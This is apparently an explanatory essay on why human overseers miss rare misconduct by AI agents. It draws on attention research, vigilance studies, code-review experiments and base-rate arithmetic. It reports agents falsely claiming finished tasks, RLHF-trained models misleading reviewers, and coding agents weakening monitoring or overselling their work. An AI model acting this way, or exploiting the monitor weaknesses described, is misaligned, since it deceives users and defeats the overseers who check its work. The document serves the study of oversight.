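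Agents may make fewer false reports when someone can check the outcome independently. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Agents told the customer that the job was done in 45% of the failed airline cases and 47% of the failed retail cases. One agent announced a $686 refund that wasn't in the database. In the telecoms cases, where the simulated customer could check the result directly, the figure was 3%. Telecoms is only one domain, though, and it may differ from the others in other ways.

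Having another AI model review the work did not solve the problem in Advani's tests. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the conversations and judged whether the agent had succeeded. They did only modestly better than chance at telling false successes from real ones, and confident closing language made them more likely to judge that the agent had finished. Newer models may be less affected by such language.

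### Training on human approval

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for sounding finished, though they did not test this. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had earlier appeared to find such an effect in simpler systems. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers people approve of. During training, an automatic score usually replaces people's judgments. For programming, the researchers rewarded a small model when its code passed two simple tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

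Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run any tests they liked. They accepted 29.6% of the model's wrong programs from before this training and 47.9% of those from after it, although the model had barely improved at the task. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, but some wrong programs now passed every test a student wrote. Before the training, wrong programs had typically failed the first test. On questions about long stories, 35 other reviewers accepted 41% to 47% of the model's wrong answers from before training and 65% to 70% of those from after it.

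Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious flaws in the training. The software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the automatic scorer did not receive the story. A model trained this way can still learn to sound convincing, but it has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

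In their ICLR blog post, Chandna and colleagues describe repeating one of the two story experiments with the full text and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the misleading behaviour disappeared. They did not repeat the tests with human reviewers, and they object less strongly to the programming experiment. They also accept that training on human approval can give a model an incentive to mislead. In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team stood by its claim and argued that real reviewers also lack the time to check long texts.

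The critique undermines the story results as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It is less damaging to the programming experiment's evidence about reviewers. The students could run any test but still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

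## Can people see what they are not looking for?

Unlike the reviewers in those experiments, an overseer usually has no warning that there is anything to find. Psychologists have studied a similar situation since the 1970s by giving people an absorbing task and then showing them something unrelated to it.

### Inattentional blindness

Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, showed people a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs, one team in white shirts and the other in black. Each viewer had to count one team's passes. About 45 seconds in, either a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla costume walked through the players for five seconds. The experimenters then asked increasingly direct questions, the last of which named the gorilla or the woman with the umbrella.

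Of the 192 viewers in the analysis, 46% showed inattentional blindness: they had not noticed her.

The 46% who missed the event is an average over 16 versions of the experiment with 12 viewers each, and the share ranged from 0% to 92%. In half of the versions, the researchers had laid separate films over one another, which made the figures look partly transparent. In the other half, which used ordinary film, 33% of viewers missed the event. Across all versions, 36% missed it when they kept a single count of passes, compared with 55% when they had to count bounced and thrown passes separately. In an extra version with only 12 viewers, the gorilla stopped among the players and thumped its chest, and six viewers missed it.

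In Simons and Chabris's experiment, the gorilla was black, and 58% of the viewers following the black team noticed it, compared with 27% of those following the white team. The woman with the umbrella wore pale colours that matched neither team, and which team viewers followed made little difference to whether they noticed her. Simons and Chabris conclude that people more readily notice an unexpected thing when it looks like what they are attending to, though they allow that what matters may instead be how different it looks from what they are ignoring. By this reasoning, a finance manager who scans a log for amounts and dates would be more likely to notice an odd payment than an odd email. This is only a guess, because watching coloured shirts is very different from reading log entries.

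Simons and Chabris think it unlikely that viewers saw the gorilla and then forgot it. They cite an earlier experiment in which a woman with an umbrella crossed the scene and researchers stopped the film at different points. About a third of viewers reported her, whether they saw the whole film or it stopped just after she left. When it stopped while she was halfway across, only 7% reported her, although she was in the last image they saw. In another early study, people who watched without a counting task always noticed her.

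### Looking without noticing

Experts doing familiar work can also miss what they are not looking for, just as these viewers did when counting passes, a task that was new to them. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The last case contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not see it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it.

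None of the untrained people who did the same search noticed the gorilla, so expertise may have helped a little. Skilled basketball players are also more likely than novices to notice the gorilla in the video. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) recounts both results but reports that expertise can also increase inattentional blindness.

A radiologist who ignores a gorilla has arguably done the job well, because it has no bearing on the patient's health. However, the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024) found five studies of the effect in radiology, and in some of them the unexpected object was a real medical problem, such as a large breast mass.

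People seem to notice danger when it is obvious. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which people looked at a photograph of a road for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive there. Only 10% failed to report a child running towards the road. More than half failed to report an adult or child standing close beside it, even though their task was to look for hazards. A side action that looks routine, like the email in the expense case, is more like the person standing beside the road than the child running towards it.

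The eye-tracking result shows why the detection chain treats looking at an action and recognising it as separate steps. Software can record that the manager opened the log and scrolled past the email, but this doesn't show that the manager recognised what the agent had done. Most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked at it.

"Blindness" may be too strong a word. Young (2024), in *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?*, describes new evidence of awareness in people who did not knowingly see the unexpected object. Nartker and other psychologists, in the 2025 paper *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, found that people who report seeing nothing still retain some information about the object. This seriously challenges theories that people perceive nothing without attention. It matters less to an overseer, who has to be sure enough of a side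 action to respond to it. But the findings do suggest that some people who answer "no" have weak evidence and a high threshold for saying "yes", so a specific question soon afterwards might draw out more than "Did you notice anything unusual?"

### Change blindness

An overseer who doesn't see an agent's action may still see its result, such as a folder with one fewer file than it had that morning or a sharing setting switched from private to public. To notice the change, the overseer has to remember what was there before and compare it with what is on the screen.

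Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, tested how well people notice differences between two versions of a photograph. They showed a photograph for about a quarter of a second, then a blank screen for less than a tenth of a second, and then the photograph again or an altered copy. The two versions kept alternating until the viewer spotted the difference or a minute had passed. The alterations were large, with an object vanishing, changing colour or moving. Ten people took part in each experiment, and all knew that something would change.

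The researchers had asked five other people to describe each picture, to separate the important parts of a scene from the unimportant ones. They counted an object as central if at least three people mentioned it and marginal if nobody did. Viewers took an average of 4.7 seconds to spot a change to something central and 10.9 seconds for something marginal, although the marginal changes covered a larger area. Some changes took them more than 50 seconds. When the researchers removed the blank screen, the average fell to 0.9 seconds.

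*Change blindness* is the failure to notice that something has changed between two views. According to Rensink and colleagues, a change normally produces a flash of movement that draws the eye to it, but a blank screen between the views hides that signal by producing a flicker everywhere. The viewer then has to search the picture item by item. Viewers found the change much faster when a word on the screen first named the part that would change, so poor visibility was not the cause.

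This also happens away from screens. In *Change Blindness*, Simons and Ambinder (2005) point out that people often miss changes even to something they are paying attention to, including the person they are talking to. In one experiment on a university campus, a man with a map asked passers-by for directions. While they talked, two people carrying a door walked between them, and the man swapped places with one of the carriers behind it. The new man differed in height, clothes and voice. Only 7 of 15 pedestrians noticed that they were now talking to someone else, though most remarked on the door carriers' rudeness.

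All seven who noticed the swap were about the same age as the two men, and those who missed it were older. The experimenters suspected that the older pedestrians had seen "a student" and taken in little else, so they repeated the test with students as the pedestrians and dressed the two men as builders. This time only 4 of 12 clearly noticed. One woman who missed the swap said she had seen only a construction worker. The groups were small, so the percentages are rough, but a tired overseer might read a log in the same way, classing an entry as "email sent" without taking in the address.

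Most people firmly believe that they would notice changes as large as these, and the pedestrians who had missed the swap were surprised to hear of it. Simons and Chabris attribute this confidence to the fact that people see a scene in detail and assume they will remember the detail. A manager who believes they would notice any large change has no reason to ask for a list of what the agent changed.

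Such a list shows reviewers where to look, much as the word naming the changing part of the picture did for viewers. Software developers already have a list like this, the line-by-line comparison of old and new code, so they don't have to remember the old version. But the comparison covers only the files someone has included in it.

### Stopping after the first find

If the manager reads the log and finds that the agent matched a hotel bill to the wrong trip, finding that error may make the manager more likely to miss others. In radiology, finding one abnormality often makes a reader more likely to miss another in the same image. Radiologists have known of this effect for over 50 years as *satisfaction of search*, and psychologists now often call it a *subsequent search miss*.

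Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, review the evidence and report that such misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error in radiology. They describe three explanations:

- The reader feels that the job is done and stops too early.
- Having found one thing, the reader looks for more of the same. In a simulated baggage check, people missed fewer second items when both were identical, such as two pistols.
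- The first find uses up attention and memory. People in laboratory searches miss fewer second targets if the first one disappears from the screen once they have found it.

Adamo and colleagues conclude that no single explanation covers all the results. In one study of chest X-rays, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, so ending the search too early cannot explain most of those misses. In simpler laboratory searches, however, people had never looked at around half of the targets they missed.

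A newer experiment gives more weight to early stopping. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests, some easy to see and some faint, and asked 60 people to find them all. They showed each faint face either alone or with an obvious one elsewhere in an otherwise identical picture. People found 58.3% of the faint faces shown alone and 48.1% of those shown with an obvious one. Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version, and their rate fell from 68.5% to 50.0%, but the researchers needed more than twice as many participants for a reliable result.

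Participants who found the obvious face but missed the faint one gave up after 12.8 seconds of searching, compared with 16.5 seconds when there was only a faint face and they missed it. Those who generally kept searching longer after a first find also found more of the faint faces. This may be because more careful people do both, but the drop was also smaller for those who searched longer, which supports early stopping as a cause. Participants had limited time, an average of 30 seconds per picture, so the result may not hold for people who are not under time pressure.

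Many older laboratory studies exaggerated the effect because of the way they counted. They looked only at cases in which people found the obvious target first, which leaves out cases where the faint target was easy enough to be found before it. The faint targets that remain are harder than average, so people would miss more of them even if the first find did no harm. Hollingworth and colleagues corrected for this. Let *a* be the rate at which people find a faint face when it is alone, and let *b* be the share of double finds in which the obvious face came first. If the first find makes no difference, the expected rate for faint faces after an obvious one is

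ab / (ab + 1 − a).

The numerator is the share of faint faces that people would find second, and 1 − *a* is the share they would miss. With *a* at 0.583 and *b* at about 0.88, the formula gives roughly 55%. The actual rate was 46.2%, so about nine percentage points of the drop remain after the correction.

Satisfaction of search applies to someone who misses a second thing of the sort they are looking for, but the hotel bill and the email are different sorts of thing. Wolfe and colleagues (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, draw this distinction for radiology, where an *incidental finding* is an important abnormality unrelated to the reason for the scan. For example, a doctor looking for pneumonia may miss a cancer. An incidental finding may be the only abnormality in the image, so a doctor can miss it without having found anything else first. Incidental findings are a closer match for side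 actions that an overseer comes across while checking the assigned task.

Radiologists are supposed to report incidental findings, but *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* (Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe, 2020) describes the rate at which they miss these findings as undesirably high. The errors persisted in a laboratory version of the task, in which people searched for three particular pictures and, at the same time, for anything belonging to three broad categories, such as animals. A manager told to check the reconciliation "and flag anything inappropriate" likewise has one precise target and one that they must recognise without knowing in advance what it looks like.

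### Evidence from code review

Most of these experiments used pictures, and many lasted only seconds or minutes. The gorilla was gone after five seconds, whereas someone reading a log can scroll back. The comparison is therefore fairly close for an overseer who watches an agent live, but weaker for one who reads the log afterward. The closest workplace evidence comes from code review, in which a programmer reads a colleague's changes at their own pace before the changes become part of a product.

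In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a code change that covered five short files. They didn't say that the first and last files each contained a fault. About half of the reviewers saw the two faulty files in the opposite order. One fault was a discount rule that left out customers at one membership level, and the other was a missing instruction that caused the program to charge the wrong shipping cost.

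| Fault | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount rule is statistically reliable. Reviewers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, which suggests that their attention declined as they went along. About three quarters of the reviewers told the researchers that a file's position had not affected their chances of finding the faults.

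Finding one fault did not make reviewers more likely to miss the other. Twenty-six people found both, and about 25 would be expected to if the two finds were independent. Fregnan and colleagues also describe an experiment in which reviewers saw a colleague's comment pointing out one bug. The comment did not lead them to overlook other kinds of bug, and it reminded them to look for a kind they would usually neglect. Satisfaction of search may therefore be weaker in code than in X-rays, perhaps because a reviewer who finds a fault in one file still has the other files to read.

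The effect of position looks much smaller in the history of real projects. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 sets of changes from 182 projects and found that 56.7% of the files reviewers saw first later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth place. Review tools list files alphabetically, so files late in the list may also differ in what they do. Attention to each file fell as the sets grew, with each extra file lowering the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. But files with more comments were no less likely to need a fix later, so the number of comments is a poor measure of how well someone has checked the code.

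Whether reviewers notice a fault appears to depend more on what they think they are looking for than on where the fault is. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security faults. It could write a user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers have long been able to break. One group received ordinary review instructions, and another learned that the researchers were interested in security problems.

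| Fault | Ordinary instructions | Told to look for security problems |
|---|---|---|
| Password written to a log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated password protection | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

Two further groups received a checklist as well as the security instruction, but they did not do reliably better, even when the checklist had only seven items, all relevant to the code they were given.

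Braz and colleagues report that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is an odds ratio, where odds are the chance of finding a vulnerability divided by the chance of missing it. Reviewers with ordinary instructions found 12% of the vulnerabilities and those in the three instructed groups found 54%, about four and a half times as many.

The reviewers' own explanations fit the research on attention. Those with ordinary instructions most often said they missed the exposed password because they were concentrating on something other than security, such as readability. The only one of them who found it worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. Lack of knowledge also explains some of the misses, especially for MD5, and an instruction cannot supply that knowledge. Even with the instruction, more than half of the reviewers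 missed the password.

*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which Braz and other researchers tested the same developers twice. Many developers missed a well-known, easily detected vulnerability the first time. When the researchers told them that the code contained a vulnerability, a significant portion of those who had missed it found it. They had the benefit of a second look, but they must also have had the knowledge to recognise it the first time.

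Of these faults, the password in the log is the most relevant to overseers because it resembles a common side action, putting sensitive data where it should not be. Only 3% of reviewers noticed it during an ordinary review, even though they were reading text, could take as long as they liked, and had no task other than finding problems. A manager checking an expense reconciliation has less reason to look for an exposed customer list than the reviewers had to look for an exposed password.

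The instruction worked because Braz and colleagues knew what sort of fault they had planted. Someone who assigns an overseer to an agent has to guess which fault to warn about, and a wrong guess can leave the overseer as unprepared as before. In 2010 Simons made a sequel to the gorilla video for viewers who already knew about the gorilla. They watched for it so intently, he recalls in *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, that they missed the other unexpected events.

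## Why do people miss rare events when they watch for a long time?

The radiologists who overlooked a gorilla had no reason to expect one, but people also miss things they expect, even when watching for them is their only job. During the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. The operators were well trained and motivated, yet they overlooked more and more submarines as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth carried it out, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council.

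### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job and published his results in 1948. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white surface like the hand of a clock, covering the same distance every second. Now and then it skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. Shalev puts the rate at 12 skips in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* puts it at about 12 per half-hour. At those rates, between one in 100 and one in 150 movements was a skip.

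Some participants watched for two hours without a break. They missed more skips after the first half-hour than during it, and their detection did not recover. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over time the *vigilance decrement*. Shalev calls it drastic, but *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a fall of about 10% after 30 minutes and a slower fall over the rest of the session.

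Mackworth also tried several variations. Participants who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour recovered fully. Having to wait for telephone instructions while watching made others worse overall, but they improved sharply when a message after an hour urged them to try harder. Another group had a second display, on which an aircraft appeared to enter a danger zone after an hour. They knew to expect more signals then, but this made no difference to how many they caught. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute the phone call's benefit to the interruption rather than the encouragement.

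The size of the decline depends on the task. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that for signals that stayed in one place, such as a light that briefly brightened, the loss was small and essentially over after about 35 minutes. The loss was larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. Since Mackworth's pointer moved, tired eyes may explain part of his result. Teichner considered none of the studies fully acceptable, and few had measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began.

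Experiments with more complicated displays have given conflicting results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one in which people watched three displays at once and their performance declined from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although their detection was far from perfect throughout. A live feed of an agent's commands is more complicated than a clock hand and consists mostly of text, so an overseer's performance may not follow Mackworth's curve.

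### Depletion, boredom and expectation

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes one group of theories in which watching is hard work that uses up limited mental resources faster than a person can restore them, so attention begins to fail. These theories are supported by evidence that detection falls further when the task is more demanding or the person lacks sleep.

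Other theories attribute these misses to monotony, which leads people to carry on mechanically while their thoughts drift. People report more of this *mind wandering* as a task goes on, and they often do better when the task is more varied. In some experiments, they did worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once, which is hard to explain if the cause is exhaustion.

Both accounts could be partly right. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which detection fell markedly under light and heavy mental loads but not under a moderate one, though this result does not always replicate. They also describe a compromise, the resource-control account, in which people keep the same mental resources but gradually stop directing them at the task. This account has had little testing.

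A different explanation is that people learn how rare the signals are and become less willing to report one. In the terms of signal detection theory, they raise their threshold. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies which found that people start out expecting too many signals and respond more often than signals occur. As they adjust, their hit rate and false alarms both fall.

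Training may give people these false expectations. In *The Watching*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, Gawron (2019) notes that trainees usually practise on frequent signals to learn what they look like. Once on watch, their performance declines more than that of experienced operators. Trainees who practised with rarer signals declined less. If the same holds for overseers, someone who learned to spot side actions from a folder full of examples could quickly lose interest in a log that has none.

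### What changes during a watch

Researchers have long disagreed about whether people also become worse at telling signals from harmless events, an ability called sensitivity (d′). Klein and Feltmate describe two experimental papers from 1963. One found only a stricter threshold for reporting a signal, while the other found a loss of sensitivity. By the late 1970s, the usual view was that sensitivity fell mainly when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

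See and colleagues challenged this view in 1995. They combined 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions, and compared sensitivity in the first and last periods of each watch. To put the studies on a common scale, they divided any drop in sensitivity by a measure of the variation in the scores. The average drop was 0.71, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, including many with slow events or nothing to remember. They concluded that people do lose some of their ability to recognise a signal.

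But a stricter threshold can look like lost sensitivity when false alarms are very rare, as Thomson and colleagues later argued. Suppose an observer's hit rate falls from 90% to 70% during a watch and the observer never raises a false alarm. A researcher who enters the same tiny false alarm rate for both periods will find that d′ has dropped by

z(0.90) − z(0.70) = 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76.

The observer may only have become more cautious. Normally this would show up as fewer false alarms, but a count of zero cannot fall.

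Thomson's team tested the idea by having people pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. For one group, the stream included the names of other animals, which are easier to mistake for a target than household objects are. The researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these other animals and found that the threshold had risen but sensitivity had not fallen. Fraulini and colleagues published a rebuttal, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson's team ignored much of the earlier research.

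In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) compared the first and last parts of a visual task in 99 young adults. They found evidence that people adopted a stricter threshold for reporting a signal, became less sensitive to signals, and had more lapses of attention. They separated these changes using psychometric curves, which show how often people report a signal at each level of signal strength. A stricter threshold shifts the curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal to respond. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep, and lapses of attention lower the top of the curve, because people miss even some of the strongest signals.

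Later studies have given less support to a loss of sensitivity. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley, 2021), an online replication, found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter threshold, but only anecdotal evidence of lower sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance* reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task. Earlier work on these data had found a highly significant loss of sensitivity, but the psychometric curves suggested lapses instead. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, also attributed most of the decline to thresholds and lapses.

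The evidence therefore best supports the view that people who watch for a long time attend less steadily and demand more evidence before reporting a signal. Whether they also become worse at recognising a signal probably depends on the task. Klein and Feltmate see no good grounds for ruling this out for all vigilance tasks. The newer findings also don't settle whether depletion or boredom causes lapses in attention, since both theories predict them.

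During a lapse, the finance manager in the earlier example could miss even an obvious side action, such as the agent deleting the whole ledger. A stricter threshold would mostly make the manager miss doubtful cases, such as an email to an address that might belong to the auditors. Along with habituation, either could have contributed to the fall in blocking by Anthropic's testers over a session.

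Some researchers doubt that the decline matters much outside the laboratory. Hancock argues that experimenters create it by forcing people to watch something they don't care about. Hemmerich and colleagues disagree, pointing to similar declines among drivers of automated cars and in military surveillance. But they also cite a study in which the sensitivity of people reading mammograms did not fall with time, and suggest that the high stakes may have helped. Setting one's own pace also helps, so an overseer who reads logs should do better than one who watches live.

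### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is a problem even for a rested overseer who has just started watching. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. Researchers measure it by comparing searches in which targets are common with searches in which they are rare, whereas they measure the vigilance decrement by comparing the beginning of a watch with the end.

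In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to respond if one disc was slightly larger than the rest. Between 2% and 36% of the rows had a larger disc, depending on the condition. People had more hits and more false alarms when these targets were more common, and both tended to fall over time. Sensitivity did not change over time.

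The best-known demonstration that people miss more targets when targets are rare came from Wolfe and colleagues in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in that study missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In 1,000 searches, that would be 35 misses out of 500 targets in the first case and 3 out of 10 in the second. Someone searching for rare targets misses fewer targets in total, so they may feel that the work is going well.

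Other laboratory studies found even higher miss rates. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of searches or fewer. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity may not explain all of those misses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, so expertise does not remove it. It also cites studies in which drivers were more likely to miss road hazards when hazards were rare.

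The "rare" targets in these experiments were often far more common than targets in the jobs the experiments imitate. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the rates of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%. Studying targets that rare in a laboratory takes a very large number of searches.

In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014), Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs used data from *Airport Scanner*, a mobile game in which players look for banned items in X-ray images of bags. They found that players detected the rarest items far less often than more common ones. A player could see banned items regularly but hardly ever see one particular kind. An overseer might likewise be used to agents that edit an extra file, but have never seen one send out a customer list.

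The effect occurs with email as well as pictures. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock had people handle messages in a simulated office email job, and malicious messages were more likely to succeed when they were rare. This study is probably the closest of these to the expense example, since participants had to pick out a harmful message from routine office work.

### Stopping sooner and demanding more evidence

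Rarity changes two decisions that a searcher makes: when to stop looking, and how suspicious something must be before they report it.

A search that finds nothing has no natural end, so the searcher has to decide when to stop. If nearly every search comes up empty, they learn that they can stop early and still be right. According to *Repeated exposure to task-relevant and task-irrelevant information*, the game *Airport Scanner* rewards this by giving players bonus points for swiping a bag through faster. A manager with 40 logs to read before lunch has a similar incentive to read each one quickly.

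The searcher's threshold also rises, and signal detection theory predicts by how much it should. Gawron gives the formula for the best threshold, β:

β = [P(N) / P(S)] × [V(CR) + C(FA)] / [V(H) + C(M)]

P(S) is the probability that a case contains a signal and P(N) the probability that it does not. V(H) is the value of a hit and V(CR) the value of correctly passing a harmless case. C(M) is the cost of a miss and C(FA) the cost of a false alarm. The observer should say "yes" only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to appear in a case with a signal as in a harmless one.

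Take a reviewer who can catch 80% of side actions at the price of wrongly flagging 5% of harmless sessions, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. If hits are worth as much as correct passes, and misses cost as much as false alarms, this reviewer makes the fewest errors by moving the threshold as follows:

| Sessions with a side action | Best threshold (β) | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
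| 50% | 1 | 89% | 11% |
| 1% | 99 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 6% | 0.003% |

The reviewer's ability is the same in every row. When side actions are very rare, a reviewer who only tries to be right as often as possible will miss 94% of them. At the lowest base rate, flagging 5% of harmless sessions is justified only if catching a side action matters about 370 times as much as avoiding a false alarm, which may well be true when the side action is leaking a customer list.

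The higher threshold seems to matter more than the shorter search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the prevalence effect. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the hit rate, but they also raised the false alarm rate, as a lower threshold would. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* also attributes the poorer detection of rare threats at airports to a shift in how readily screeners report a threat.

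In a newer study, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare ones. If so, rarity and long watches may cause some misses in the same way, by giving people too little to keep them interested. But a target that appears in 10% of searches is still common compared with most estimates of how often agents misbehave.

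### How rare is misconduct by agents?

One such estimate comes from the research organisation Transluce. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, reports on 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. An AI model judged the record of each session against detailed written criteria for two behaviours:

- *Monitor evasion*: the agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission.
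- *Overselling*: the agent makes overconfident, misleading or false statements about its work, such as declaring an unfinished task done.

The judge marked a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as when the agent put unreviewed code straight into a live product.

| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
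|---|---|---|
| Public SWE-chat dataset | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The rate of about 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to the public sessions. With both sources combined, it is about 1.1%. The gap between the sources may reflect different tasks, models or working habits. Because of this gap, one overseer could see a severe case about every 50 sessions, while another at a different organisation might review thousands without seeing any.

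Monitor evasion counts as a side action, while overselling is closer to the false reports that Smyth and colleagues studied. Adding the two rates could overstate the share of sessions with misconduct, because one session can contain both.

The figures also don't cover side actions in general. An agent that emailed out a customer list would count only if it had also weakened a review or misreported its work. The figures come only from coding, and the judge could assess only what the session record contained. Zhang's team took particular care not to wrongly label cases as severe, which makes the cases it counted more credible but may have left out others. The rates don't measure how often users noticed what the agents did.

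Anthropic's far lower figure, mentioned earlier, is fewer than 0.01% of completions, and one session can contain many completions. If every session had 100 completions and at most one bad one, 0.01% of completions would be 1% of sessions. The two organisations also looked for different behaviour in different models, so their figures don't necessarily conflict.

### Five hundred flags for eight side actions

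Suppose a firm runs 10,000 agent sessions and 10 of them contain a side action. This 0.1% base rate is illustrative and lies between Transluce's rates for its own sessions and for the public ones. The reviewer from the threshold example checks every session, with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side action | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 500 | 9,490 | 9,990 |
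| Total | 508 | 9,492 | 10,000 |

The reviewer catches eight of the ten side actions, which is much better than people managed in most of the experiments described so far. But only 8 of the 508 flags are real, or 1.6%. In general, the share of flags that are real is

pH / (pH + (1 − p)F),

where *p* is the base rate, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate. When *p* is very small, even a low false alarm rate produces far more false flags than real ones, because it applies to nearly all of the sessions. At the 1.9% rate of the public coding sessions, the same reviewer would raise about 640 flags, and 24% of them would be real.

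If each flag takes 15 minutes to investigate, a reviewer needs 127 hours to get through 508 flags, or about 16 hours for every side action found. The reviewer has about a 45% chance of investigating 50 flags without finding a real one. Someone who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 98.4% of the time.

Judging the reviewer by accuracy would make things worse, because it would favor a colleague who calls every session harmless. That colleague classifies 99.9% of sessions correctly, compared with 95% for this reviewer, but misses every harmful one.

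Since false alarms cost the reviewer time and missed side actions often go unnoticed, the easiest lesson to draw from this experience is to flag less. If the reviewer does so with no change in ability, the results over 10,000 sessions look like this:

| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Side actions caught, out of 10 | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 8.0 | 500 | 1.6% |
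| 1% | 56% | 5.6 | 100 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 2.7 | 10 | 21% |

This looks like improvement to the reviewer and to a manager who sees only the flags. The queue shrinks from 508 flags to about 13, and a much larger share of them are real, but the number of missed side actions rises from two to about seven.

Gawron describes a theory of the vigilance decrement, the "vicious circle" hypothesis, which predicts that the reviewer would shift further in this direction. In this theory, observers estimate how common signals are partly from how often they say "yes". A stricter threshold makes them say it less often, so signals seem rarer than they are, and the threshold rises again. Gawron notes that research has not clearly separated this theory from its rivals, but a reviewer who never learns about misses would have little information to correct the estimate with.

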